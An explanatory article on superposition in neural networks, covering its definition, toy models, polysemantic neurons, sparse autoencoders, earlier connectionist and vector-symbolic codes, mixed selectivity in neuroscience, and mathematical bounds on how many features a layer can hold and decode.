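# Superposition in neural networks: how more features than dimensions are represented, and what toy models show about it

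## What superposition is, and how it differs from neurons with several meanings

In artificial neural networks, superposition is the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "the text is in French" or "the picture contains a dog". A layer with 1,000 dimensions can represent at most 1,000 features if each gets a direction at right angles to all the others. A layer in superposition represents more than that because its feature directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, which means that an active feature also shifts the readings for the features it overlaps. The interference is tolerable if most features are absent from most inputs.

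In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the idea its present form and trained small networks that show it. Superposition matters most to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's internal quantities how it arrives at its outputs. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) list other things researchers have used it to explain, including why errors fall in a regular way as networks grow and why tiny changes to an input can easily fool a network.

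### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result, and then usually applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each output number is the activation of one neuron, and the full list for one input is the layer's activation vector. If the layer has m neurons, this vector is a point in an m-dimensional activation space with one axis per neuron.

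Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. The loss in the toy models is mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the outputs and their targets. Because of the squaring, one error of 2 adds as much to the loss as four errors of 1.

A direction in activation space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a single neuron is the special case that lies along an axis. The best-known evidence that other directions can carry meaning comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", which suggests that a single direction represents the change from male to female.

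The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases. In the version that Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, write down, each feature i has a fixed direction wᵢ, and the activation vector h is approximately the sum of those directions, each scaled by the feature's value xᵢ:

h ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

If only features 1 and 3 are active, with values 2 and 0.5, the layer holds 2w₁ + 0.5w₃. Only this last step, the weighted sum, is linear. Whether a text is in French, for example, is a complicated function of its characters, and the network may need several layers to compute it.

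*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. Language models such as GPT-2 small place the days of the week around a circle, and some recurrent networks store a token's position in concentric shells. The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute, and whether a feature appears linear can depend on how it is defined. For example, the survey describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers reading its activations could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but they reached 99% when the pieces were labelled "mine" and "yours" instead. A researcher who had tried only the colours might have concluded that the network stored the board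 nonlinearly.

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. "Any function of the input" is too broad, since it makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". "Any property that people can understand" is too narrow, since a network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on chemical properties nobody has named yet. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. The toy models avoid the problem because the experimenter makes up the inputs and defines each coordinate of the input vector as a feature.

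### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Some neurons represent a single feature, while others respond to several. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes both kinds in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Some neurons in this model respond to curves in one particular orientation and to very little else. Another neuron, numbered 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny bonnets, rather than some subtle quality that cats and cars share.

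A neuron like this is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single feature is called monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which can't be examined separately.

In language models clean neurons seem to be rare. Lawrence Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. The explanation captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. (Some of the failures may be GPT-4's fault, so this is weaker evidence than a count of neurons with demonstrably separate meanings would be.)

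One observation by Olah and colleagues hinted at a cause. InceptionV1 contains a neuron that detects cars, with windows above and wheels below. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car signal goes instead to several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The researchers named this superposition and guessed that it lets the network use fewer neurons, because later layers can still tell whether a car or a dog was there as long as the two seldom appear together.

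Elhage and colleagues turned the guess into a general hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by using nearly perpendicular directions. They gave two mathematical reasons why this might work. First, high-dimensional spaces have room for enormous numbers of nearly perpendicular directions. Second, although compressing a vector into fewer dimensions normally destroys information, one can often recover the original vector if most of its entries are zero, as they are when features are sparse.

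*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours to show the role of sparsity. Amounts of red, green and blue are stored in a plane, along three arrows 120 degrees apart. A dark red, with red at 1/3 and no green or blue, lands on the same point as a salmon, with red at 1 and green and blue both at 2/3, because equal amounts of all three cancel. If at most two of the three may be present, each point stands for only one colour.

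If the superposition hypothesis is right, some neurons must be polysemantic, because m neurons cannot provide a separate neuron for each of more than m features. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Chan's post is mostly about the distinction between polysemanticity, which people observe, and superposition, which is one explanation of it. He gives the example of a small network trained to multiply two numbers, x and y, which can use the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Its neurons respond to x and y jointly, so they look polysemantic to anyone who expected an "x neuron" and a "y neuron", even though the network has four neurons for only two quantities. Training can also make neurons polysemantic by accident in networks with more than enough neurons for their features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, therefore still class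 superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

### A definition in two parts

Separating the observation that neurons have several meanings from superposition, its proposed explanation, requires a definition of superposition that does not mention neurons. Elhage and colleagues (2022) gave one using a matrix W with m rows, whose n columns are the feature directions. The representation exhibits superposition if WᵀW, the table of inner products between all pairs of directions, is not invertible. When every feature has a direction of its own, this amounts to checking whether n exceeds m, since WᵀW can never be invertible if it does. But WᵀW is also non-invertible for a network that keeps two features out of three and drops the third (giving it a direction of length zero), even though no features in that network share space.

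Prieto and colleagues add a test of whether the features are really there. Fix a tolerance ε. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

- **Overlap.** Each feature in the set has at least one other feature in the set whose direction is not at right angles to its own, so that their inner product is not zero.
- **Recovery.** There is a single decoder, meaning a map from the activation vector back to feature values, whose score R² is at least 1 − ε for every feature in the set.

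The score for feature i, where x̂ᵢ is the decoder's estimate, is

R²ᵢ = 1 − (average of (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²) / (variance of xᵢ)

The numerator is the decoder's mean squared error. The denominator is the mean squared error from always guessing the feature's average value. Perfect recovery scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and a decoder that does worse than that scores below 0. With ε = 0.05, the decoder has to account for 95% of each feature's variance. The averages weight inputs by how often they occur, so a code that fails badly on one input in a million can still pass.

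Without the recovery condition, almost any set of directions would count as superposition. For example, suppose a layer stores two independent on/off features along the same direction, so that it holds only their sum, x₁ + x₂. The features overlap completely, but a sum of 1 could come from either one. The best any decoder can do in that case is output 0.5 for each feature, so R² is 0.5 however rare the features are. Without the overlap condition, every ordinary layer with one feature per neuron would count as superposition.

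This definition of superposition does not require more features than dimensions. For example, two features at 60 degrees to each other in a plane overlap, and a linear map can recover both exactly, so they meet the definition. The main case of interest is when features outnumber dimensions. For this case, Shi and colleagues count how many features a decoder can recover per dimension. That number cannot exceed 1 if all the feature directions are at right angles to each other.

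### Three codes in two dimensions

The definition is easiest to check on layers with two neurons, where every direction is an arrow in the plane.

If two features lie on the neuron axes, with w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), then neuron 1 represents only x₁ and neuron 2 represents only x₂. Both neurons are monosemantic, the inner product of w₁ and w₂ is zero, and there is no superposition.

If both arrows are turned by 45 degrees, they become w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (−0.71, 0.71). Neuron 1 then holds 0.71(x₁ − x₂) and neuron 2 holds 0.71(x₁ + x₂). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the arrows are still at right angles, because their inner product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, and the inner product of the activation vector with w₁ still returns exactly x₁. This code therefore fails the overlap condition and is not in superposition, even though both neurons are polysemantic.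 A rotation changes what each neuron responds to but not the angles between features, which is why Prieto and colleagues state their definition in terms of those angles.

The last code has five features, with arrows of length 1 pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network with five features and two dimensions, and it learned this arrangement when each feature was absent from 90% of inputs. Neighbouring arrows have an inner product of 0.31, and non-neighbouring arrows have one of −0.81. When only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the activation vector's inner products with the five arrows are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The last four numbers are interference. The overlap condition holds for all five features.

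Whether the five features can be recovered, and so whether their arrows are in superposition, depends on the data. Suppose each feature is active independently with probability p, and its value when active is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If only one feature is active, recovery is exact, because the activation vector's direction identifies the feature and its length gives the value. Recovery can fail when two or more are active. For example, the two neighbours of feature 1, both at full strength, add up to an arrow of length 0.62 along w₁, which is also what feature 1 produces alone at a value of 0.62. For small p, the chance that two or more features are active is roughly proportional to p², while the variance of each feature is roughly proportional to p. The unexplained share of the variance is therefore roughly proportional to p, and it drops below any chosen tolerance once the features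 are rare enough. If all five are active on every input, recovery fails because two numbers have to represent five independent values.

How well the features can be recovered also depends on the decoder. A linear decoder gets R² = 0.4 on the pentagon at any p, because two dimensions can carry only two-fifths of the variance of five equal, independent features. Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear when a linear decoder is enough and non-linear when it isn't, as with the pentagon.

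### When the axes matter

The rotated code is harmless as long as nothing downstream treats the axes specially. A ReLU does, and it can map two different inputs to the same output. Both features at value 1 give the vector (0, 1.41), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Feature 2 alone at value 2 gives (−1.41, 1.41), which the ReLU turns into the same vector, (0, 1.41). The unrotated code, with non-negative feature values, passes through the same ReLU unchanged.

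A layer has a privileged basis when something in the architecture, usually a nonlinearity applied to each neuron separately, singles out its axes. This encourages features to align with neurons during training but doesn't guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues see superposition as pushing against this alignment.

Other parts of a network have no such axes. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the layers communicate through a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector through one matrix and adds to it through another. Rotating the whole stream and undoing the rotation in those matrices would leave the network's function unchanged, so the stream's individual coordinates need not mean anything. Features can still be in superposition there, because the angles between them do not depend on the axes.

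In practice, a transformer's residual stream can have special axes. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) examined a 200-million-parameter transformer and found extreme values concentrated in particular coordinates, typically 20 to 60 out of 1,280 per layer. Models trained with random rotations inserted around the stream performed just as well, so the special axes served no purpose. After ruling out other causes, they suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately. Small models since trained without Adam had no such outliers.

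### Sparse autoencoders

In a toy model, the feature directions are the columns of W, so they can be read off directly. In a trained language model they are unknown, and much of the later evidence depends on estimating them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate small network that takes an activation vector h from one place in the model, computes a much longer list z of non-negative numbers, and rebuilds h as Dz, a sum of the columns of a learned matrix D weighted by the entries of z. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term is the rebuilding error and the second, the sum of the entries of z times a constant λ, pushes most of those entries to zero. The columns of D have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise the network could reduce the second term by shrinking z and lengthening the columns, without making z any sparser. Some versions drop the second term and keep only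 the k largest entries. Each column of D is a candidate feature direction. Researchers look at the inputs that make its entry in z large, guess what they have in common, and test the guess by adding the direction to the model's activations and watching the output. Lee and colleagues describe a well-known example, a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that steers the text towards the Golden Gate Bridge. The method assumes that activations are sparse sums of directions. Barez and colleagues point out that it can also return interpretable directions from a layer with no superposition, so finding many readable features does not by itself prove that the layer holds more features than dimensions.

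## Earlier ideas of shared codes in connectionism, vector algebra and neuroscience

The idea that one group of neurons can represent many things at once is decades older than the toy models. In the 1980s, connectionists, who modelled thinking with networks of simple units, called it distributed representation. They used the term for several different things, only some of which are superposition.

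### Sixteen coloured shapes

In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) distinguishes the term's meanings using an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. The example has sixteen stimuli, made up of four shapes in four colours, and each neuron is either on or off.

A local code gives every stimulus its own neuron, such as one for red triangles and another for red squares. This takes sixteen neurons, but the code can represent any set of stimuli at once. A neuron in the next layer can use a weighted sum to respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles. A linear classifier could also detect red by adding the activities of the four red neurons, even though the code has no separate feature for red.

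Eight neurons can represent every combination of four colours and four shapes if each neuron stands for one colour or one shape. A red triangle then activates two neurons. Olah calls this composition, and it is often what people in machine learning mean by "distributed". Its great advantage is that what a network learns about red also applies to red shapes it has never seen. Hinton promoted this automatic generalisation in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986). This code does not use superposition, because each of the eight features has its own neuron.

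Four neurons can represent up to 2⁴ = 16 stimuli if each stimulus gets its own on/off pattern. This is an extreme form of superposition, with more stimuli than neurons, but the code can represent only one stimulus at a time. If 0001 means "red triangle" and 0010 means "blue square", the two together turn on the same neurons as 0011, which stands for a different stimulus.

Olah argues that composition and superposition trade off because both use the same limited set of activation patterns. A group of m on/off neurons has 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so n can't exceed m. If only one item occurs at a time, the neurons can represent 2ᵐ items. Sparse features lie in between, since the combinations that hardly ever occur leave patterns free for other features. Thorpe described a mixed code of this kind, in which neurons A and B together mean "green"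 and D and E together mean "square".

Elhage and colleagues give biological examples of the two extremes. Visual neurons that encode spatial frequency must be able to represent white noise, which contains all frequencies at once, so superposition is of little use there. A motor area that selects one of several well-separated targets to reach for needs to represent only one target at a time, so it could tolerate a lot of superposition.

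### Coarse coding and the 1980s

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) asked how best to encode the position of a dot with on/off units. A local code divides the space into small, non-overlapping zones and gives each zone a unit. They measured accuracy by how many different codes the dot passes through as it moves a standard distance. The local code's accuracy grows only as the d-th root of m, where m is the number of units and d is the number of dimensions of the space.

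Their alternative, coarse coding, uses large overlapping zones, so that each dot turns on many units. The code changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, and a dot moving in a straight line crosses every zone whose centre lies within one radius r of the line. Accuracy is therefore proportional to

m · r^(d−1)

Doubling the radius in a six-dimensional space multiplies accuracy by 2⁵ = 32, even though each unit on its own has become vaguer.

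Coarse coding only works if few features are present at once. When several dots fall inside the same zone, different arrangements of dots turn on the same units. As a rule of thumb, zones should be about as wide as the gap between features that are present together. If a local code would already have about half its units active, coarse coding can only make the encoding worse. Superposition needs sparsity for much the same reason.

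Nearby dots turn on nearly the same units. Hinton and colleagues wanted this overlap because what the network learns about one position then carries over to its neighbours. They used the word "interference" for harmful carry-over between unrelated items. In superposition, however, the features that share space may be unrelated.

The same chapter comes much closer to superposition when it turns from dots to words. The task is to get from a word's spelling to its meaning, where a meaning is a set of semantic features. Each unit in a middle layer responds to a set of w words, and each word turns on u units. An active unit sends input to every feature that belongs to any word in its set, and a feature comes on only if all u active units send it input. The features of the correct word always pass this test. A wrong feature passes only if, by chance, some other word in every one of the u sets has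 it. If a fraction p of words have the feature, the probability of this is

[1 − (1 − p)^(w−1)]^u

For p = 0.01, u = 40 and w = 160, the result is about 0.00012, with four times as many words as middle units. For p = 0.1, the network would turn on almost every feature for every word. The scheme has more items than neurons, needs sparse features, and removes interference with a threshold, which are the main elements of the later toy models. But the calculation assumed the word sets and did not show that training would produce them.

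Hinton and colleagues trained a small network of this type on 20 words with 20 middle units, and it got 99.9% of meanings right. Removing a middle unit typically raised errors slightly for several words instead of wiping out one word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, 140 answers were wrong, and 83 of those were exactly the meaning of another word. They compared these substitutions to deep dyslexia, in which a patient may read PEACH aloud as APRICOT. The experiment is good evidence that words can share units, but with 20 units for 20 words, it doesn't test whether a network will learn to represent more words than it has units.

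The philosopher Tim van Gelder made "superposition" central to his 1989 thesis, *Distributed Representation*, which defines distribution as the representation of several contents over the same space. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* reports that he later treated this as a matter of degree. His notion is broader than the modern one and also covers the rotated code with two features at right angles, because both features use the same two neurons.

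### The binding problem

Adding patterns together also loses information about which features belong together, and more neurons do not necessarily help. Suppose one group of units encodes a dot's horizontal position and another its vertical position. Dots at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) activate the units for x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂, but so do dots at (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁). Hinton and colleagues called this the binding problem.

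The binding problem is distinct from interference. When a code represents a red triangle next to a blue square, all four features can be perfectly readable without showing which color goes with which shape. Elhage and colleagues set this problem aside and treat the scene simply as "red", "blue", "triangle" and "square" occurring together.

One way to solve the binding problem is to give each combination of features its own unit, but the number of combinations grows quickly. *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations* argues that the problem comes from assuming separate units, and that units with graded responses to many overlapping combinations greatly reduce it. Systems now known as vector symbolic architectures use vector algebra for binding instead.

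Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, described symbolic structures in terms of roles and fillers. In "Mark ate the fish", Mark fills the role of agent and the fish fills the role of object. Each role and each filler is a vector. Multiplying every element of a filler f by every element of a role r binds the two, giving a grid of products called the tensor product. The sentence is stored as the sum of the grids for the two role-filler pairs.

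Multiplying the stored grid by the agent's role vector r₁ gives

(r₁·r₁) f₁ + (r₂·r₁) f₂

where f₁ is Mark and f₂ is the fish. If the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the answer is exactly f₁. If their inner product is 0.1, a tenth of the fish leaks in. The drawback is size. Roles and fillers with 100 elements each need 10,000 units, and using the result as a filler in another structure needs a million.

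Smolensky also used the word "superposition", for adding the patterns. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) credits him with the formal principle. In his sense the word refers only to adding feature directions, however many there are. He often required the patterns to be linearly independent so that different structures would be sure to get different sums. He noted the drawback that n such patterns need at least n units. Requiring independence rules out the main case of modern superposition, in which there are more features than dimensions. He did allow for overloading, where a structure is too large for its network and the representation, in his phrase, "saturates gracefully".

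### Querying a sentence

Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, found a way to stop the vectors growing. He replaced the tensor product with circular convolution, written ⊛ here. For two vectors c and x of length m, element j of the result is

(c ⊛ x)ⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢ xⱼ₋ᵢ

where subscripts wrap around, so that −1 means the last element. In effect, this takes Smolensky's grid of m² products and sums it along m wrapped diagonals, which leaves a vector of length m. An approximate inverse of c, written c*, has the same elements in reverse order except for the first, which stays in place. Convolving c ⊛ x with c* gives back x plus noise, provided that the elements are random, with mean 0 and variance 1/m.

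Plate's encoding of "Mark ate the fish" adds a vector for eating to the two bound pairs:

t = eat + agent ⊛ mark + object ⊛ fish

The adding step is often called bundling. To ask who ate, one convolves t with agent*:

agent* ⊛ t = agent* ⊛ eat + agent* ⊛ agent ⊛ mark + agent* ⊛ object ⊛ fish

The middle term is a noisy copy of "mark", and the other two resemble no stored word. The result is too noisy to use directly, so Plate passed it to a clean-up memory, which holds the exact vector of every known item and returns the best match.

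With m = 512, the inner product of the result with "mark" averages 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.13. For an unrelated item, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.09. The highest score among 1,000 unrelated items would typically be only about 0.3, so "mark" is easy to identify as the match.

Plate gave a similar figure for capacity: vectors of 512 elements can comfortably store three pairs drawn from 1,024 items. Identifying three pairs takes slightly less than 2 × 3 × log₂ 1,024 = 60 bits, which he admitted is an inefficient use of 512 numbers. Storing the pairs this way is possible because the vector only has to identify the items, and their exact values come from the clean-up memory. Patyk-Łońska, Czachor and Aerts describe another of his simulations, in which that memory held several thousand 512-element vectors.

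The arithmetic also shows how capacity grows. The variance of the noise is roughly proportional to k/m for k bundled pairs, and the largest of n random scores grows only like the square root of log n. The width required is therefore roughly proportional to k log n. Adding items to the vocabulary costs little, while adding pairs to the bundle costs a lot. (Compressed sensing, which studies the recovery of sparse vectors from few measurements, has bounds of a similar form.)

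Pentti Kanerva's version, which he called hyperdimensional computing in a 2009 introduction, typically uses vectors of 10,000 random bits. Binding is exclusive-or, which outputs 1 wherever two vectors differ. Binding with the same role vector a second time recovers the filler exactly. Bundling takes the majority bit in each position. Two unrelated vectors agree in about 5,000 positions, with a standard deviation of 50. Querying a bundle of three role-filler pairs gives a vector that agrees with the right filler in about 7,500 positions. With 101 pairs, the agreement drops to about 5,400, which is still eight standard deviations above chance.

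These systems meet the modern definition of superposition if the clean-up memory counts as the decoder. With 1,024 fillers and two roles, there are 2,048 possible pairs, each with its own direction in 512 dimensions, and they can be read as long as few are present. But the engineer creates this overlap deliberately, by drawing the vectors at random, and keeps a list of them. In a trained network, the directions are learned to suit the data, and no one has a list of what they are.

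Binding could make that list harder to reconstruct. *Relational Composition* (2024) points out that a network might bind properties to things using "ID" vectors, which refer to an object without describing it. A researcher looking for meaningful directions could then find features that correspond to nothing in the input or the output.

### Mixed selectivity

Some neurons in the brain also respond to more than one thing. Ivanitskiy and colleagues recount that the famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron" responded to Lisa Kudrow too. The two actresses starred in the same sitcom, so this is a weaker example than a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. When a neuron's response depends on several task variables together, neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity.

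*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) makes the best-known argument that such mixing is useful. The researchers analysed recordings of 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys saw two pictures in a row and then had to either recognise the sequence or reproduce it. Twelve sequences and two tasks make 24 conditions. For each condition, the neurons' average responses form a vector, and the dimension of the activity is the number of independent directions those 24 vectors span. If each neuron had added up separate effects of the task, the first picture and the second picture, the dimension could not have exceeded 8. The researchers found that it was close to the maximum of 24.

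A high dimension matters because it lets a simple readout make more distinctions. For example, a downstream neuron might need to fire when exactly one of two yes/no variables, a and b, is true. If the population only contains neurons that respond to a, to b or to weighted sums of them, no weighted sum with a threshold can make this distinction. Adding one neuron that fires only when both are true solves the problem, because a + b − 2ab is 1 when exactly one variable is true and 0 otherwise. On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, the dimension fell, although the identity of the pictures could still be decoded from the activity. This links the mixing to behaviour, but a correlation on error trials can't establish that the loss of dimension caused the errors.

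Orhan and Ma (2015), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. When two objects appear together, many cortical neurons respond with something like a weighted average of their responses to each object alone. Orhan and Ma calculated how well an ideal decoder could recover each object from such responses. Some common forms of mixing made this much harder, usually more so than a large increase in noise or a large drop in the neurons' responsiveness. The loss grew with the number of objects.

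A small example shows why. Suppose two neurons encode objects with values a and b as

r₁ = 0.6a + 0.4b and r₂ = 0.4a + 0.6b

Without noise, a can be recovered exactly as 3r₁ − 2r₂. If each neuron has independent noise with variance 1, the estimate of a has noise with variance 3² + 2² = 13, compared with 1 for a neuron that encoded only a. If both neurons used identical weights, no decoder could separate the objects. Consistent with this, Orhan and Ma found that the loss of precision is smaller when the weights vary more across neurons.

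The two findings are compatible because they involve different kinds of mixing and different readout tasks. The prefrontal neurons combined variables nonlinearly, as the "both" neuron does, which created new dimensions for sorting a fixed set of conditions. Averaging adds no dimensions and pushes the responses to different objects closer together, which makes it harder for the brain to estimate each object separately from noisy activity.

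Neither result demonstrates superposition in its main sense. Rigotti and colleagues had 237 neurons for 24 conditions, so dimensions were not scarce, regardless of how many things each neuron responded to. The averaging problem is closer to interference, since one object disturbs the reading of another, but it can also occur when there are as many neurons as objects.

### From word senses to the superposition hypothesis

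Elhage and colleagues trace the superposition hypothesis to *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* by Arora, Li and colleagues (final version 2018), the earliest reference they knew of to superposition in artificial neural networks. The paper proposed that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if each were a separate word.

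Their theorem starts from a simple model of text. A topic vector c drifts slowly as the text goes on, and the probability of each word is proportional to exp(c·v), where v is the word's vector. Under this model and some further assumptions, one linear map turns the average vector of the words found around any given word into approximately the vector of that word itself. The claim about senses follows in two steps. If a fraction q of the uses of "tie" are about clothing and the rest about matches, its average surroundings are q times the clothing surroundings plus 1 − q times the match surroundings. A linear map preserves weighted sums, so

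v(tie) ≈ q · v(tie, clothing) + (1 − q) · v(tie, match)

To test this, the researchers replaced two unrelated words in a large body of text with a single invented word and retrained the vectors. The invented word's vector lay close to the plane through the two original vectors. The rarer word contributed more than its frequency would suggest, which makes rare senses easier to find.

Recovering the senses of a real word is harder, because there are endless ways to write one vector as a sum of others. Arora and colleagues assumed that all words draw on a shared stock of meanings. They used sparse coding, a family of methods that includes the later sparse autoencoders, to find about 2,000 vectors, which they called atoms of discourse. Every word vector is roughly a combination of at most five atoms. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that the most important atoms for "tie" lie near words for clothing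 and words for competition records. A test covering 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses involved picking each word's true senses from a list that included false ones. The method did about as well as non-native speakers of English.

The word vectors had 300 dimensions, so n ≈ 2,000, m = 300 and k ≤ 5. Of the older ideas, this is the closest to superposition as researchers now understand it. Unlike Plate's vectors, these came from training. The weakness is that the researchers chose the number of atoms themselves and did not show that any network reads the atoms back out. Gabriel Goh's 2016 essay *Decoding the Thought Vector* extended the approach to vectors that represent things other than words.

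Meanwhile, work on polysemantic neurons in vision models led Olah and colleagues to name superposition in a 2020 article, part of a series called the Circuits thread. Cheung and colleagues had already used the name in 2019 for storing several complete models in one set of weights. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues brought together the work on embeddings and on neurons. They built the toy models to show unambiguously that a neural network represents features in superposition, which, as far as they knew, nobody had yet done.

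## How many features fit, and which decoders can read them

In a layer with m dimensions, the number of directions that barely overlap grows exponentially with m. A decoder can read far fewer features at the same time, and how many depends on the kind of decoder. Even when a decoder that knows the directions would succeed, someone who sees only the activations may be unable to work out the directions.

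### Counting nearly perpendicular directions

Suppose we build n vectors by setting each of their m coordinates to +1/√m or −1/√m at random. Each vector has length 1, and the inner product of any two is the average of m random signs, which is usually close to zero. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it exceeds μ in size is at most 2exp(−mμ²/2). There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is below n²exp(−mμ²/2). As long as this number is at most 1, some choice of vectors keeps every overlap within μ. That is the case for any n up to

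exp(mμ²/4)

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng give this proof in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026). The exponential count is often credited to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 result about mapping points into fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them.

For m = 4,000, the formula guarantees about 22,000 directions with overlaps of at most 0.1, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ with overlaps of at most 0.2. Doubling the width squares the number for a given overlap limit. The guarantee is useless in narrow layers. For m = 1,000 and μ = 0.1, it gives only 12 directions, although a 1,000-dimensional space has 1,000 perpendicular ones.

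### The overlap that no arrangement avoids

A short proof shows how much overlap is inevitable once n exceeds m. Let all the directions have length 1, and let G = WᵀW be the table of their inner products. The diagonal entries of G are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. The sum of their squares is smallest when all m are equal to n/m, which makes it n²/m. But the sum of the squared eigenvalues is also the sum of all the squared entries of G, and the diagonal accounts for n of that. The rest is the total squared overlap:

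Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m

Shi and colleagues check this bound on the pentagon, where it equals 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. Each arrow has an inner product of 0.31 with two of the others and −0.81 with the other two. The squares add up to 1.5 per arrow, or 7.5 for all five, which is the smallest total possible.

Dividing the total by the n(n − 1) ordered pairs gives the average squared overlap. The largest can't be smaller than the average, which leads to the Welch bound:

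max |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √[(n − m) / (m(n − 1))]

When n is much larger than m, the right-hand side is close to 1/√m, or 0.016 for m = 4,000.

Unit vectors that reach the minimum total form a tight frame. Equivalently, WWᵀ equals n/m times the identity matrix, so the vectors cover every direction of the space equally. If all pairs also have the same overlap in absolute value, the vectors form an equiangular tight frame, and these are exactly the sets that reach the Welch bound. For example, three unit vectors 120 degrees apart form an equiangular tight frame, with every inner product equal to −1/2. The pentagon is tight but not equiangular, and its largest overlap is 0.81, above the Welch bound of 0.61. Equiangular sets contain at most m(m + 1)/2 vectors, so they can't provide exponentially many directions.

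### What a linear decoder picks up

Small overlaps between pairs do not guarantee that a decoder can read a sum of many directions. Suppose k features are active with value 1 and their directions are random. The simplest decoder estimates feature i by taking the inner product of the activation vector with wᵢ. Every other active feature adds an error with mean 0 and variance 1/m. These errors are independent, so their sum has a standard deviation of about

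√(k/m)

For k = 100 and m = 4,000, this is 0.16. Readouts are 1 ± 0.16 for active features and 0 ± 0.16 for inactive ones, so a threshold of 0.5 seems to separate them easily.

The difficulty is the number of inactive features. Each has a probability of about 0.0008 of reading above 0.5, so if n is 100,000, about 80 of them will do so, nearly as many as the number of active features. Widening the layer to 9,200 dimensions reduces the expected number of these false positives to about 0.1.

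In general, the width has to grow like k log n, as it did for Plate's bundles of role-filler pairs. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a version of this for any fixed set of k active features with values between −1 and 1. If the directions are random and there is no other noise, all n readings are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

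m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

The bound is conservative. In simulations with 40,000 trials per setting, a Gaussian estimate like the one above matched the observed failure rate more closely as failures became rarer.

### When every input has to work

Garg and colleagues set the stricter requirement that a single linear map read every combination of k active features to within ε. Keeping all overlaps below ε/k is one way to meet it, because k overlaps then add up to less than ε even if they all have the same sign. Putting μ = ε/k into the packing formula gives a sufficient width of 4k² ln(n)/ε².

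With n = 100,000 and ε = 0.5, this comes to 4,600 dimensions for k = 5. For k = 100 it comes to 1.8 million, which is useless because 100,000 dimensions would give each feature its own.

The main result of Garg and colleagues is that no other linear scheme does much better. When n is large compared with k³, the width must be at least of order

(k²/log k) · log(n/k)

This holds even if the decoder reads each feature along a different vector from the one that stores it. For any narrower layer, the proof constructs an input that the decoder misreads. In such a layer, every set of about n/4k features contains a pair in which the readout of one feature picks up more than ε/k from the other. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then implies that some feature's readout picks up that much from at least 2k others. At least k of those others contribute with the same sign, so activating k of them and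 no other features pushes the reading off by more than ε.

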